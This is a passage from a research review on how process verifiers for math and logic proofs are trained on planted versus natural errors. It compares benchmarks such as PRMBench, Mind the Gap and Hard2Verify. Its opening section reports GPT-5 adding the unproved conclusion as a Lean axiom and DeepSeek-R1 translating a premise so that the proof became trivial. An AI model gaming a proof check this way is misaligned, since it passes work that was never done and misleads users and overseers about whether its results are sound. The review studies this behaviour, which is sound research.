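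*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied translations that models wrote while trying to solve a problem. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received 303 logic problems in English. They had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove or disprove the conclusion.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of omission. A *missing axiom* is a premise that the model never translated. Without it, a proof may fail. A *dropped antecedent* is the loss of the "if" part of a rule, as when "every number divisible by 4 is even" becomes "every number is even". This makes the rule stronger, so a proof may succeed when it should not, and Lean would accept it.

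When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, misreading was not the main cause of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, classified 124 wrong answers and found that 29 of them (23%) rested on an unfaithful translation. The judge missed some unfaithful translations, so the true figure may be higher.

One error that it missed occurred in a problem with the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a link between Tokyo and the last summer Olympics, which the premises do not state in the required form. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. Kim and colleagues classify this as an omission because the translation left out the actual premise. DeepSeek-R1 had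 even written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly but could not complete the proof, and then added the conclusion as a new axiom. This happened in a version of the experiment that fixed the translation before the proof began, so a program could find the added axiom by comparing the two stages. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs of this version. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself.

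Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition because a correct translation already exists, but it can't reveal DeepSeek-R1's misreading, which appears in both. Only a comparison with the English premise could expose that misreading, and the judge missed it even after making that comparison.

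## Do corruption methods plant omissions and dropped conditions?

Some corruption methods plant omissions, but usually as a small share of their errors, and the errors they plant as "dropped conditions" tend to be false statements. One in eight of the solutions that Song and colleagues edited for *PRMBench* is in a category for missing conditions. Chi and Wang put a missing prerequisite in 4.3% of their examples and a dropped condition in 9.7%. Two other projects plant little except omissions, but neither was meant to train a verifier. *Mind the Gap* deletes steps to train a model that fills gaps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) insert steps too early so that the model learns to correct itself as it writes.

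| Design | What changes | What happens to the later steps | Share of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o rewrites part of a correct solution | GPT-4o may rewrite them too | 12.5% of edited solutions |
| Chi and Wang | a program corrupts or removes one deduction | the program recomputes them | 4.3%, plus 9.7% dropped conditions |
| *Mind the Gap* | a program deletes one to three steps | they stay as they were | every edit, with about 20% of solutions left intact |
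| Ye and colleagues | a program inserts a later step too early | the proper step follows as a correction | every edit, though some do no harm |

### Omissions written by a language model

Song and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each type of error they wanted GPT-4o to plant. They denote a test case by (Q′, A, S′), for question, answer and solution. This notation allows a changed question, but the error types they describe involve changes only to the solution.

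The description of a missing condition covers absent premises, assumptions and necessary conditions, so it fits two different failures. A solution may lack something it needs, such as the check in the square-root example, or the solver may assume a condition that the problem doesn't state. In the second case, the solver has added a condition rather than left one out. The description illustrates this case with a problem that calls for separate cases, which the solver handles by the standard method instead. For example, someone asked to simplify √(a²) for a real number a might answer a, which is wrong when a is negative.

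The table lists the eight categories that contain faults, with results for PRMs, people and GPT-4o. The score is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for faulty steps, and random guessing gets about 50. The PRM average omits two Skywork models because the paper gives conflicting figures for them.

| Category | Solutions | Average score of 12 PRMs | Human score | Faulty steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected (%) | Faulty steps that GPT-4o rejected (%) |
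|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 758 | 49.8 | 80.2 | 5.4 | 70.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 758 | 51.8 | 81.7 | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| Contradiction of an established fact | 757 | 60.5 | 84.8 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 758 | 56.8 | 85.0 | 54.5 | 74.3 |
| Rule that does not apply here | 757 | 54.8 | 81.3 | 58.7 | 80.4 |
| False claim stated with confidence | 757 | 63.5 | 86.1 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
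| Missing condition or prerequisite | 756 | 53.6 | 81.6 | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Subtly altered statement | 750 | 58.7 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 39.3 |

A ninth category contains 165 correct solutions that take different routes to the answer. It tests whether a verifier rejects sound but unfamiliar work.

The counts are nearly equal by design, so they don't measure how often models make each kind of error. Redundant steps aren't mathematical errors, and Song and colleagues treat circular reasoning as a form of redundancy. Excluding those two categories, missing conditions make up a sixth of the remaining edited solutions.

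The PRMs did worse on missing conditions than on any of the five categories of false or contradictory statements. The gap in the averages is small because the weaker PRMs scored close to 50 on almost everything. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM tested, scored between 71 and 79 on the other five categories and only 60 on missing conditions, where it rejected about a quarter of the faulty steps. GPT-4o, which had written the errors, rejected a smaller share of faulty steps for missing conditions than for any other category.

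People had much less trouble with missing conditions. Their score of 81.6 is within the range of their scores on other categories, so the labels can't be mostly arbitrary. However, three volunteers divided the nine categories among themselves, so each human score comes from one person judging only 50 solutions.

The labelling may still explain part of the models' difficulty. Solutions in the missing-condition category have an average of 2.5 steps marked as faulty, even though the error is an omission. A verifier that correctly flagged the first affected step in every solution, and no others, would flag only 40% of the marked steps.

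Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark. They asked whether each edited solution "could happen", whether it was actually wrong, and whether the error suited its category. More than 92% of the sample passed. That is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but Song and colleagues don't break the result down by category. If most of the solutions that failed were in the missing-condition category, they could make up a large part of it.

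Omissions can also turn up in other categories. One published example asks for the value of

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8),

which is 1/8. The edited solution correctly reduces the product to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). It then takes a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, makes a mistake in evaluating that sum, and observes that the sum doesn't help. Finally, it states that the product "remains the same" and that the answer is 1/8.

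Song and colleagues classify this as a contradiction of established facts. But the sum formula is true and the calculation of the product is missing, so the final answer is an unjustified leap to a true conclusion. Two PRMs, ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B, gave this leap the lowest score of any step in the solution, 6.3 and 35.8 out of 100 respectively. Verifiers can evidently give low scores to some true but unsupported steps, at least when a useless detour comes before them.

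In the last line of the same solution, GPT-4o wrote that "the mistake" did not change the value of x. A solver unaware of the mistake would hardly write that, so the text shows that the error was planted deliberately.

### A fact removed from a symbolic proof

Chi and Wang use a program to plant errors, which gives them more control. The program works backwards from a target conclusion, using templates for logical rules, until it has a complete chain of deductions from known facts. A prover checks each step. The program then chooses a step to corrupt and an error type that suits the rule used there. A language model translates the correct and corrupted chains into prose, using the same background story and names for both so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

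Of the 20,000 examples in the final training set, 54% confuse "or", "and" and "exactly one of", and 869 (about 4%) have a missing prerequisite. Chi and Wang adjusted the mixture so that the most frequent templates would not dominate, so these shares also reflect a design choice.

One of these concerns a baker called Monkey Buns, and the goal is to prove that he never took over the family bakery. Under the relevant rule, he is cheerful if *exactly one* of two statements is true: he makes animal-shaped pastries, and baking brings him joy. In the story he is often gloomy, so the statements must be both true or both false.

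| Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 establish that he delivers his pastries himself, never dresses up as a monkey and is content to stay in town | Steps 1–3 are the same |
| Step 4: he makes animal-shaped pastries | *missing* |
| Step 5: he makes these pastries and is gloomy, so baking brings him joy | Step 4: he is gloomy, so baking brings him joy |
| Step 6: he spent his childhood in a small coastal town | Step 5: the same conclusion |
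| Step 7: he never took over the bakery | Step 6: the same conclusion |

The correct chain establishes that he makes pastries and infers from this that baking must also bring him joy. The corrupted chain never establishes that he makes them, so as far as it shows, both claims could be false, and its conclusion about joy is unsupported. Because that conclusion is still true, recomputing the later steps changes nothing, and the chain ends with the right answer.

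This is the formal counterpart of "Clearly only 1 works". The conclusion about joy can still be derived, so Chi and Wang's ordinary prover check would discard this example too. For missing prerequisites, they instead check whether the chain has established each fact before using it.

For training, they label the unsupported step and everything after it as faulty, so the last two conclusions count as correct in one chain and faulty in the other.

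The example is easier than most natural leaps in that the corrupted step includes the rule it uses. The rule mentions the pastries, but the step's list of facts doesn't, so a verifier can find the gap by comparing the two if the prose translation keeps both. A solver who writes "clearly" usually doesn't say which rule is supposed to apply.

Chi and Wang illustrate the template for a dropped condition with a rule of the form "if P, then both Q and R", where Q is false and R is true. P must therefore be false, but the corrupted step ignores that Q is false and concludes that P is true.

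That conclusion contradicts the rule and the known facts, so a verifier can refute it without checking the solution for omissions. The step is also faulty because P would not follow even if Q and R were both true. The rule only allows inferring Q and R from P.

Some natural dropped conditions have a similar effect. A solver who forgets that x ≥ −1 will wrongly declare −2 a solution. But the template cannot produce a solution that overlooks the word "negative" and then makes only true statements. The 9.7% figure therefore overstates how many examples resemble solutions that forget a requirement but contain only sound steps.

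However, the 4.3% figure understates how many examples contain claims that may be true but lack support. Such claims can also come from a template that reverses an implication and one that makes two steps rely on each other's conclusions. Together with the missing prerequisites, these two templates account for 15.6% of the examples.

### Gaps made by deletion

*Mind the Gap*, which presents the gap-filling model CoT-Bridge, starts with complete solutions from a synthetic collection called ScaleQuestMath and splits them into steps at blank lines. It uses only solutions with at least six steps, since very short solutions have few places for a gap. A program then applies the following rules.

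- With a probability of 20%, it leaves the solution intact, so that the model also learns when to add nothing.
- Otherwise, it deletes one or two steps from a solution of up to ten steps, and one to three from a longer one.
- It may delete the opening step but always keeps the last one.
- It records each deletion as a gap and the deleted text as the correct way to fill it.

The program doesn't test whether a deletion matters. If the square-root solution were long enough to qualify, deleting its routine expansion would count as a gap just as deleting the check would.

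The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 588,000 of these examples and kept 10,000 for testing. The model had to identify the two steps that had something missing between them and write the missing text. The table compares it with two larger or similar models that received only instructions, and with a method that proposes a gap between every pair of steps.

| Method | Proposed positions that were right (%) | Deletions found (%) |
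|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, instructions only | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, instructions only | 34.0 | 33.6 |
| CoT-Bridge | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| A gap between every pair of steps | 21.0 | 79.6 |

The last row looks odd because a method that proposes every position should find 100% of the deletions. The averages probably count each intact solution as zero, since it has no deletions to find. About 20% of the solutions are intact, which would reduce a perfect result to roughly 80%.

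The paper's figure for superfluous proposals supports this reading. By definition, it should be 100% minus the share of proposals that were right, or 22% for CoT-Bridge, but the paper reports 1.6%. The two figures are consistent if the model made no proposal in about a fifth of the solutions and those solutions counted as zero in both averages. If so, CoT-Bridge found about 98% of the deletions in damaged solutions, and about 98% of its proposals there were right.

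Such a high rate suggests that the model learned to do more than recognize insufficient arguments. Some deleted steps must have been routine, and a reader who checked only whether the argument still held would not flag those gaps. ScaleQuestMath solutions probably have a regular level of detail, so a model trained on hundreds of thousands of them can learn which step usually comes next.

At positions the model identified correctly, the replacement text also scored well for similarity to the deleted text, with an average BERTScore of about 0.97 out of 1, calculated from the published totals. BERTScore compares meaning and doesn't check the mathematics, so a replacement with a plus sign where the original had a minus could still score highly.

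The researchers then ran CoT-Bridge on two existing collections, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT. It added about 709,000 steps to the 395,000 solutions in MetaMathQA and 1.6 million to the 859,000 in NuminaMath-CoT, nearly two per solution in each. Nobody had marked the real gaps in these solutions, so we cannot calculate how many of them the model found.

In one example, CoT-Bridge filled a gap in the solution to a problem that asks how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The original solution notes that the totals run from 2 to 16, then adds 1 to 15 and answers 16. CoT-Bridge added that there are 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 possible totals. The gap is natural, but many graders would accept it because the reader can fill it in.

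The evidence about the other additions is indirect. A PRM scored 95% of the steps added to MetaMathQA and 84% of those added to NuminaMath-CoT above 0.9. These scores measure whether a step is correct, but a correct step may still be unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1 compared 1,000 pairs of solutions from each collection, rating each solution out of 10. The average rating was 7.9 for the original MetaMathQA solutions and 8.4 for those with added steps. For NuminaMath-CoT, the averages were 7.5 and 8.2. The rating instructions rewarded detailed intermediate calculations, which gave the longer solutions an advantage.

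A training experiment gives better evidence that the positions matter. A small Qwen model trained on the original NuminaMath-CoT solutions averaged 52.9% on six benchmarks. Adding steps to the solutions at random positions raised the average to 53.5%, and adding them at the positions CoT-Bridge chose raised it to 56.3%. The chosen positions were evidently places where more explanation helped a learner, but a verifier has to decide whether the solution is unacceptable without that explanation.

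### Steps that come too early

Ye and colleagues plant a mistake that models already tend to make. They work with iGSM, a collection of school-level word problems in which a program generates both the problem and its solution. A solver can calculate each quantity only after calculating the others it depends on. The most common reasoning mistake is to start on a quantity too soon, which Ye and colleagues also call skipping steps. Models trained on iGSM make this mistake, and so do GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

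In one problem, the number of film studios at a school equals the number of daypacks in each dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio. A solver who starts with the film studios cannot calculate their number, because neither of the other two quantities is known yet.

To imitate this, Ye and colleagues take a correct solution and, before a given step, insert a random later step from the same solution. The proper step then follows as the correction. A program can do this without understanding the mathematics. Each inserted step comes from a correct solution, but the work that should have come before it is missing.

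Some of these insertions are harmless. The problem states the numbers of daypacks and messenger backpacks, so a solver can write them down in either order. Ye and colleagues accept such false errors and report that, in this setting, models trained with the method did nearly as well as models trained on carefully constructed mistakes and corrections.

The planted mistake covers a large part of the errors on iGSM, partly because the problems were designed to need no everyday knowledge and only simple arithmetic. Real mathematical problems allow many other kinds of error, and Ye and colleagues suggest only that their method could be adapted to such problems.

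They also describe a test that shows why errors of similar form can differ in how hard they are to detect. A simple classifier used the internal activations of a model trained only on correct solutions to predict whether a given quantity was ready to be calculated. It was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but when the model had just started on a quantity too soon, the classifier detected the mistake only about 60% of the time. Some drop is expected, because the model had already got these cases wrong. A planted step chosen at random will more often be an easy case.

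### Which designs change more than one step?

Li and colleagues rewrite only one step. Most of Chi and Wang's templates also corrupt a single step, but the program then recomputes the steps after it. Their missing-prerequisite template removes a step, and the fault appears in the next one. *Mind the Gap* removes up to three steps, while Ye and colleagues add one and remove none.

GPT-4o's edits for *PRMBench* can be much larger. One problem is to find the value of x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The correct solution has 21 steps. GPT-4o kept the first seven and replaced the other 14 with five new ones. In these, it assumed that the value is 2, substituted x + 1 for x² and wrote that simplifying confirms the assumption.

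Song and colleagues classify this as circular reasoning, but it also leaves out a short calculation:

x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 = x² − x + 1 = (x + 1) − x + 1 = 2.

A solver who guessed the answer and then worked backwards might write something similar, but no change to a single step of the original would have produced it.

Changing more steps doesn't by itself cover every kind of omission. *Mind the Gap* always keeps the final step, and its model can mark a gap only between two existing steps, so the model isn't trained to recognise a solution that stops too early. *PRMBench* has no category for unfinished solutions, and Chi and Wang's published examples of missing prerequisites and false deductions both reach a statement about the goal.

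None of the four designs has a category for answering a different question either, although such failures were common in *AdvancedMathBench*. The planted mistranslations described earlier remove premises from a problem, but the errors are in a formal statement of the problem, not in a solution to it. The closest case is in *PRMBench*, where a solver assumes a condition that isn't in the problem.

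## Do models trained on planted errors recognise natural ones?

Models trained on planted errors sometimes recognise natural ones, but the most direct test found that they did so much less often than with planted errors. One small model in that test recognised 94% of the planted errors in Sudoku solutions and only 8% of the natural ones. In two other projects, training on planted errors helped somewhat with natural ones, although the resulting verifiers were weak. None of the three projects measured how well a model recognises a missing justification.

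### An injector that reproduced the natural errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to notice and correct their own mistakes with less computation than reinforcement learning requires. They took their approach from self-driving cars. A model trained only on perfect driving doesn't learn how to return to the middle of the lane, so engineers shift the camera view during training and teach the model to steer back.

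The researchers used two tasks. One was to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out the smaller multiplications and additions. The other was to solve a 4×4 Sudoku using only "naked singles", cells where just one number is still possible. The three models, from the Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 families, had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

For each model and task, Wu and colleagues trained one version only on correct solutions and a second on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. They followed each planted error with a step announcing a mistake and then the correct step. For example, a solution might contain the incorrect sum 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, then the announcement of a mistake, then the correct total, 96,252. They trained this second version to predict the announcement and the correction but not the error itself.

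To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers read mistakes that two models had made after training on correct solutions, then wrote a program to plant similar ones. Half the errors it plants in additions involve a wrong carry, and most of the others change one or two digits. For Sudoku, half the planted moves are invalid, such as putting a number in a row that already contains it. The other half fill a cell that isn't a naked single.

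In the test, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and had the trained model continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step flagged a mistake. The planted errors came from the program, and the natural ones from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
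|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition dropped drastically in every combination of model and task except Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Even there, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the three models and nothing for the third.

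To test whether this happened because the program planted the wrong errors, the researchers collected 100 multiplication solutions with natural calculation errors and had the program plant 10,000 errors in the step where each solution first went wrong. The program reproduced the exact natural error at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3.

"At least once in 10,000" is a lenient standard, because an error that the program plants once in every 1,000 attempts is almost certain to turn up (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.99995). But for 70% of Qwen2.5's natural errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the program had a better than 15% chance of planting exactly that error. Recognition also fell less for Qwen2.5 than for gemma-3 on this task, as we would expect if a close match helps, although two models are too few to show a trend.

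Wu and colleagues report no such check for Sudoku. Natural errors that the program rarely or never planted could therefore partly explain the fall from 94% to 8%.

### Why the same mistake can be harder to recognise

Wu and colleagues conclude that training errors have to match a model's own errors in context as well as in general form. Context could matter partly because of where the errors occur. The program plants errors at random, so most of them fall in calculations that the model can do correctly, and it can detect them because it predicts a different result. A natural error occurs in a calculation that a closely related model got wrong. If the trained model tends to make the same mistake, the wrong result will match its prediction. The classifier that Ye and colleagues used to detect premature steps, described earlier, had a similar problem with mistakes the model had actually made.

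Sudoku fits this explanation less well. The researchers chose the task partly because a model can check a move against the grid without solving the rest of the puzzle, yet recognition was still poor.

Someone could test the explanation by planting errors in the same steps where natural errors occurred. If recognition stayed low, an error's location would matter more than the error itself.

Wu and colleagues tested models that were continuing a solution, so their results may not hold for a separate verifier. A separate verifier may be good at the calculations that the solver finds hard, in which case it would have less trouble with the solver's natural errors. But using a separate verifier doesn't guarantee that training on planted errors will transfer to natural ones. Such training improved FormalRx-8B, the separate mistranslation detector discussed earlier, far more on planted errors than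 on natural ones.

The scoring doesn't count false alarms. A model that flagged every step as wrong would catch every error, so even a rate of 100% may not show that a model can tell wrong steps from correct ones. False alarms probably don't explain the gap between planted and natural errors, though, because they would raise both rates.

The experiment also contains no omitted justifications, because each step is a calculation or a move, with no written reason that a solver could leave out. It therefore doesn't show that recognition would fall further for failures that the program never produces. A model may have learned to spot gaps from its other training, and planted errors of a different kind needn't destroy that ability. But recognition fell this far even though the program covers nearly all the natural errors, which suggests that adding an "omission" template to a corruption program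 would not guarantee that a verifier recognises natural omissions.

### A verifier trained on corrupted logic

Chi and Wang trained a separate verifier, Llama-3.1-8B, on their corrupted chains of logical deductions and measured its F1 on *ProcessBench*, where the errors are natural.

| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
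| 5,000 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The average score improved at each stage, although the training data came from symbolic logic rather than mathematical solutions. The first 5,000 examples helped most on grade-school problems, while the OlympiadBench score fell at first and rose later.

The scores are still low, and a comparison with guessing shows how low. Suppose a guesser calls a solution with n steps correct with probability p, and otherwise names one of the steps at random. The guesser accepts a share p of the correct solutions and locates the error in a share (1 − p)/n of the faulty ones. The best choice is p = 1/(1 + √n), which gives

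F1 = 2 / (1 + √n)².

On the table's scale, guessing would score about 14 on eight-step solutions and 19 on five-step ones. An average of 19.2 is therefore better than guessing on long solutions but not clearly better on short ones.

The untrained model scored well below the guesser, which suggests that its verdicts were lopsided. For example, a verifier that accepted 98% of correct solutions and located 2% of errors would have an F1 of 3.9. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to accept and reject solutions in more sensible proportions rather than from recognising errors better. Chi and Wang's main results include only the F1 scores, so we can't separate these effects. We also can't tell whether the verifier improved on missing justifications, because *ProcessBench* doesn't record error types.

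Training on natural errors has produced much higher scores. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, list an average of 58.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K. But that model was already specialised for mathematics before it was trained as a verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Chi and Wang also tested their verifiers on logic problems. A base model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a verifier chose one. When the untrained model chose, the average score over seven benchmarks was 0.528 for Llama and 0.567 for Qwen. Chi and Wang's verifiers raised these scores to 0.591 and 0.615, while the best verifiers trained on other data reached 0.575 and 0.610. The errors in these solutions are natural, so the training transferred to some of them, at least in a field close to the training data. However, this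 kind of test counts a solution as a success if it reaches the right answer, even if it skips a necessary step.

### Verifiers for particular kinds of error

For *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) trained six verifiers, each on one kind of planted error. Two of the kinds involve misreading the problem. A *context inconsistency* gets a fact from the problem wrong, as when someone in the problem gives away two apples and the solution uses three. An *instruction inconsistency* fails to follow the problem's instructions, as when the solver answers 0.25 but the answer should be a fraction. The other four kinds are contradictions between steps, calculation errors, false facts and invented facts, so none of the six covers missing justifications.

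A language model, Llama-3-70B, planted the errors in two stages. It first checked whether a step in a correct solution was suitable for a given type of error. For a context inconsistency, for instance, the step had to repeat information from the problem. Then, given the problem and the correct steps so far, it wrote a faulty next step. Planted context errors therefore tend to contradict the problem's text openly. This procedure would not produce a solution that overlooks the word "negative" in the problem and never mentions it.

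To build the natural test set, annotators collected 50 of ChatGPT's solutions to MATH problems for each kind of error. The scores below are ordinary F1 scores, from 0 to 1.

| Kind of error | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.529 | 0.513 |
| Average of all six kinds | 0.499 | 0.484 |

The verifiers did about as well on natural errors as on planted ones, in clear contrast to Wu and colleagues' results. However, their scores had less room to fall, since on planted errors they missed 44% of the faulty steps on average and about half of their flags were wrong. With only 50 solutions of each kind, differences of a few hundredths could also be due to chance.

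The choice of test solutions probably helped as well. The annotators selected each solution because it contained the kind of error the verifier was meant to detect, so the test sets were not a random sample of ChatGPT's errors. A verifier in ordinary use would also encounter errors that fit none of the six descriptions.

In another test, Li, Luo and Du used the six verifiers together to choose the best of 64 solutions to each problem. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the chosen answer was right for 58% of MATH problems. This fell to 56% without the verifier for instruction inconsistencies, 55% without the one for context inconsistencies, and 53% without the one for calculation errors. The verifiers for misreadings evidently helped on natural solutions, though less than the one for calculation errors.

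The combined verifier could miss even plain calculation errors. In one published example, a solver calculating the surface area of a box wrote 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70. The verifier gave that step a score of 0.87, where a score near 1 is supposed to mean the step is sound.

### Contradictions and missing support

Verifiers might miss omissions because of how planted examples are paired. Suppose a verifier is trained on two versions of a solution that are identical up to a certain step, where one continues correctly and the other continues with a false statement. The verifier can tell them apart by checking whether that step contradicts the problem or the earlier steps, so it never has to learn to check whether the earlier steps support it.

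This depends on what the pair contains. The square-root problem from earlier allows at least three kinds of pair.

| Correct version | Corrupted version | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 | (x + 1)² = x² + 1 | the second equation is false |
| The solver checks 1 and −2 and keeps 1 | "Clearly only 1 works" | the second version gives no reason |
| "The only real solution is x = 1", after the check | the same sentence, with the check deleted | the steps before the sentence |

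A verifier that looks only for contradictions would judge the first pair correctly but could not tell the two versions apart in the other pairs. To judge the second pair, a verifier must check whether the step is supported, unless it learns to treat the word "clearly" as a sign of error. The third pair removes that shortcut because the sentence being judged is the same in both versions. If the explanation is right, the problem comes from using only false statements as the corrupted versions, not from using pairs.

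Wu and colleagues' Sudoku task gives some support to the explanation. Suppose a cell could still hold either 2 or 3. Writing 2 breaks no rule and may turn out to be right, but the solver has no reason yet to prefer it, so the move resembles an unjustified leap. When the researchers planted only invalid moves, the model did not learn to correct errors, so they added unsupported moves like this one. They report this in a single sentence and give no figures. Even with the unsupported moves added, Qwen2.5 recognised only 8% of the natural errors.

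Two verifiers trained on natural errors rather than planted pairs have a similar weakness, so the explanation can't be complete. Pala and colleagues labelled errors in model-written solutions as mathematical mistakes or as inconsistencies with the question or earlier steps. On *PRMBench*, whose errors are planted, their verifier scored 61.7 on missing conditions and between 66.3 and 75.0 on the five categories of false or contradictory statements. The Qwen model trained on PRM800K scored 52.9 on missing conditions and between 58.7 and 68.5 on the other five. Natural training data could have the same bias if most of its labelled errors are false statements, but these scores don't show whether that is the cause.

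In an example from *R-PRM* (2025), a solver testing numbers in order skips 19 and goes straight to 23. Two PRMs trained on model-written solutions gave the step after the omission high scores, 0.99 and 0.86. The study's verifier, which writes an analysis before giving a score, tested 19, found that its result disagreed with the solution, and gave the step 0.05.

The verifier did the missing work and found a contradiction. This only helps when the missing work would change the result. "Clearly only 1 works" leaves out a check, but doing that check would confirm the claim.

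Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trained a verifier on pairs in which both steps may be true. They paired a correct step with a later step from the same solution, and labelled the later step faulty because it came too early. For the square-root problem, the verifier might have to rank "Square both sides" above "The only real solution is x = 1" as the first step. Neither step is false, so looking for false statements would not help the verifier choose between them.

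They train on the difference between the two scores. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ the score of the faulty one, the loss is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If both steps score 0.9, the loss is about 0.69. If the faulty step's score falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.37. Ordinary training would instead compare each score with its own label. The table shows the results on *PRMBench*. "Gradual" means the training introduced the harder pairs later.

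| Training | Faulty steps accepted (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen PRM | 69.3 | 95.4 |
| Pairs from human labels | 61.1 | 92.4 |
| Pairs from human labels, gradual | 60.6 | 92.8 |
| Early steps added, each step scored separately | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Early steps added, in pairs, gradual | 47.1 | 87.3 |

Adding the early steps made little difference when training scored each step separately, but a large difference when it compared steps in pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the verifier learns the wrong thing because of the pairing itself. The final verifier also rejected more correct steps, so it had become stricter in general. Strictness doesn't explain all of the change, though, because Agrawal and colleagues found a better trade-off between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones across a range of cut-offs.

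These figures combine all the categories in *PRMBench*, most of which involve false or contradictory statements. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from better detection of false statements. Agrawal and colleagues report similar trends on the natural errors in *ProcessBench*, which has no categories.

Their method of choosing pairs may also have removed some of the most useful examples. They discarded any pair in which the model gave the faulty step the higher score, because they considered such pairs usually too hard to learn from reliably. A model that gives a higher score to a true statement made too early than to the proper next step is making the kind of mistake that training needs to correct. Some early steps are harmless, however, as in Ye and colleagues' data, and labelling them as faulty teaches the verifier to reject sound work.

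### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of planting errors, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on planted errors and another on an equal amount of natural errors, then test both on natural omissions. A brief search found no such comparison, and no critic trained on planted errors and then tested separately on each type of natural error.

Li, Luo and Du come closest in one respect, because they used two training sets of the same size, 12,000 examples each. One contained examples with planted errors, and the other contained model-written solutions with rollout labels from Math-Shepherd. The table gives the percentage of problems for which a verifier picked a correct answer from 64 solutions. All the verifiers used the same small base model, LongFormer.

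| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, six verifiers | 94 | 57 |
| Planted errors, one verifier | 89 | 54 |
| Math-Shepherd, one verifier | 91 | 54 |

Training on planted errors gave better results than training on rollout-labelled data only when each kind of planted error had its own verifier. With one verifier for each data set, the planted errors did slightly worse on GSM8K and equally well on MATH. The two data sets differ in their labels as well as their errors, since the planted set marks a known error and rollout labels are only estimates. The test also counted only final answers, so a verifier got no credit for rejecting an unjustified solution whose final answer was correct.

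## Which verifiers and checking methods catch gaps in naturally written proofs?

The best general-purpose models locate the first error in natural proofs far better than specialised PRMs do, but several other large models do worse than the best PRM. Smaller models can improve when they are trained on natural proofs or given a set of specialised prompts that direct them to look for different faults. However, most published scores combine omissions with false statements, so we know less about how well any of these verifiers catches gaps. One check of a model that judges completeness suggests that gaps remain a weak point, since 10 of its 13 known mistakes on 200 solutions were cases where it accepted a solution with a missing step.

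### How well do verifiers judge proofs by strong models?

Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Experts judged 780 of the 1,860 steps faulty. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no faulty step.

Verifiers that did well on *ProcessBench* did much worse here. The F1 score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 to 37.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and from 58.0 to 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7.

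The PRM's 37.3 is higher than the score from naming steps at random, which would rarely pick the right one and, by the formula given earlier, would score about 12 on solutions of this length. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as worse than random guessing because they assume a guesser would be right half the time on faulty solutions.

The weaker critics failed mainly by accepting too much. We can work out by how much, because the balanced accuracy M and the F1 score F together determine the two rates behind them:

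M ± √(M² − M × F).

The formula doesn't show which rate is which, but Pandit and colleagues report that weaker critics accept almost every step. The table gives the results for judging individual steps.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
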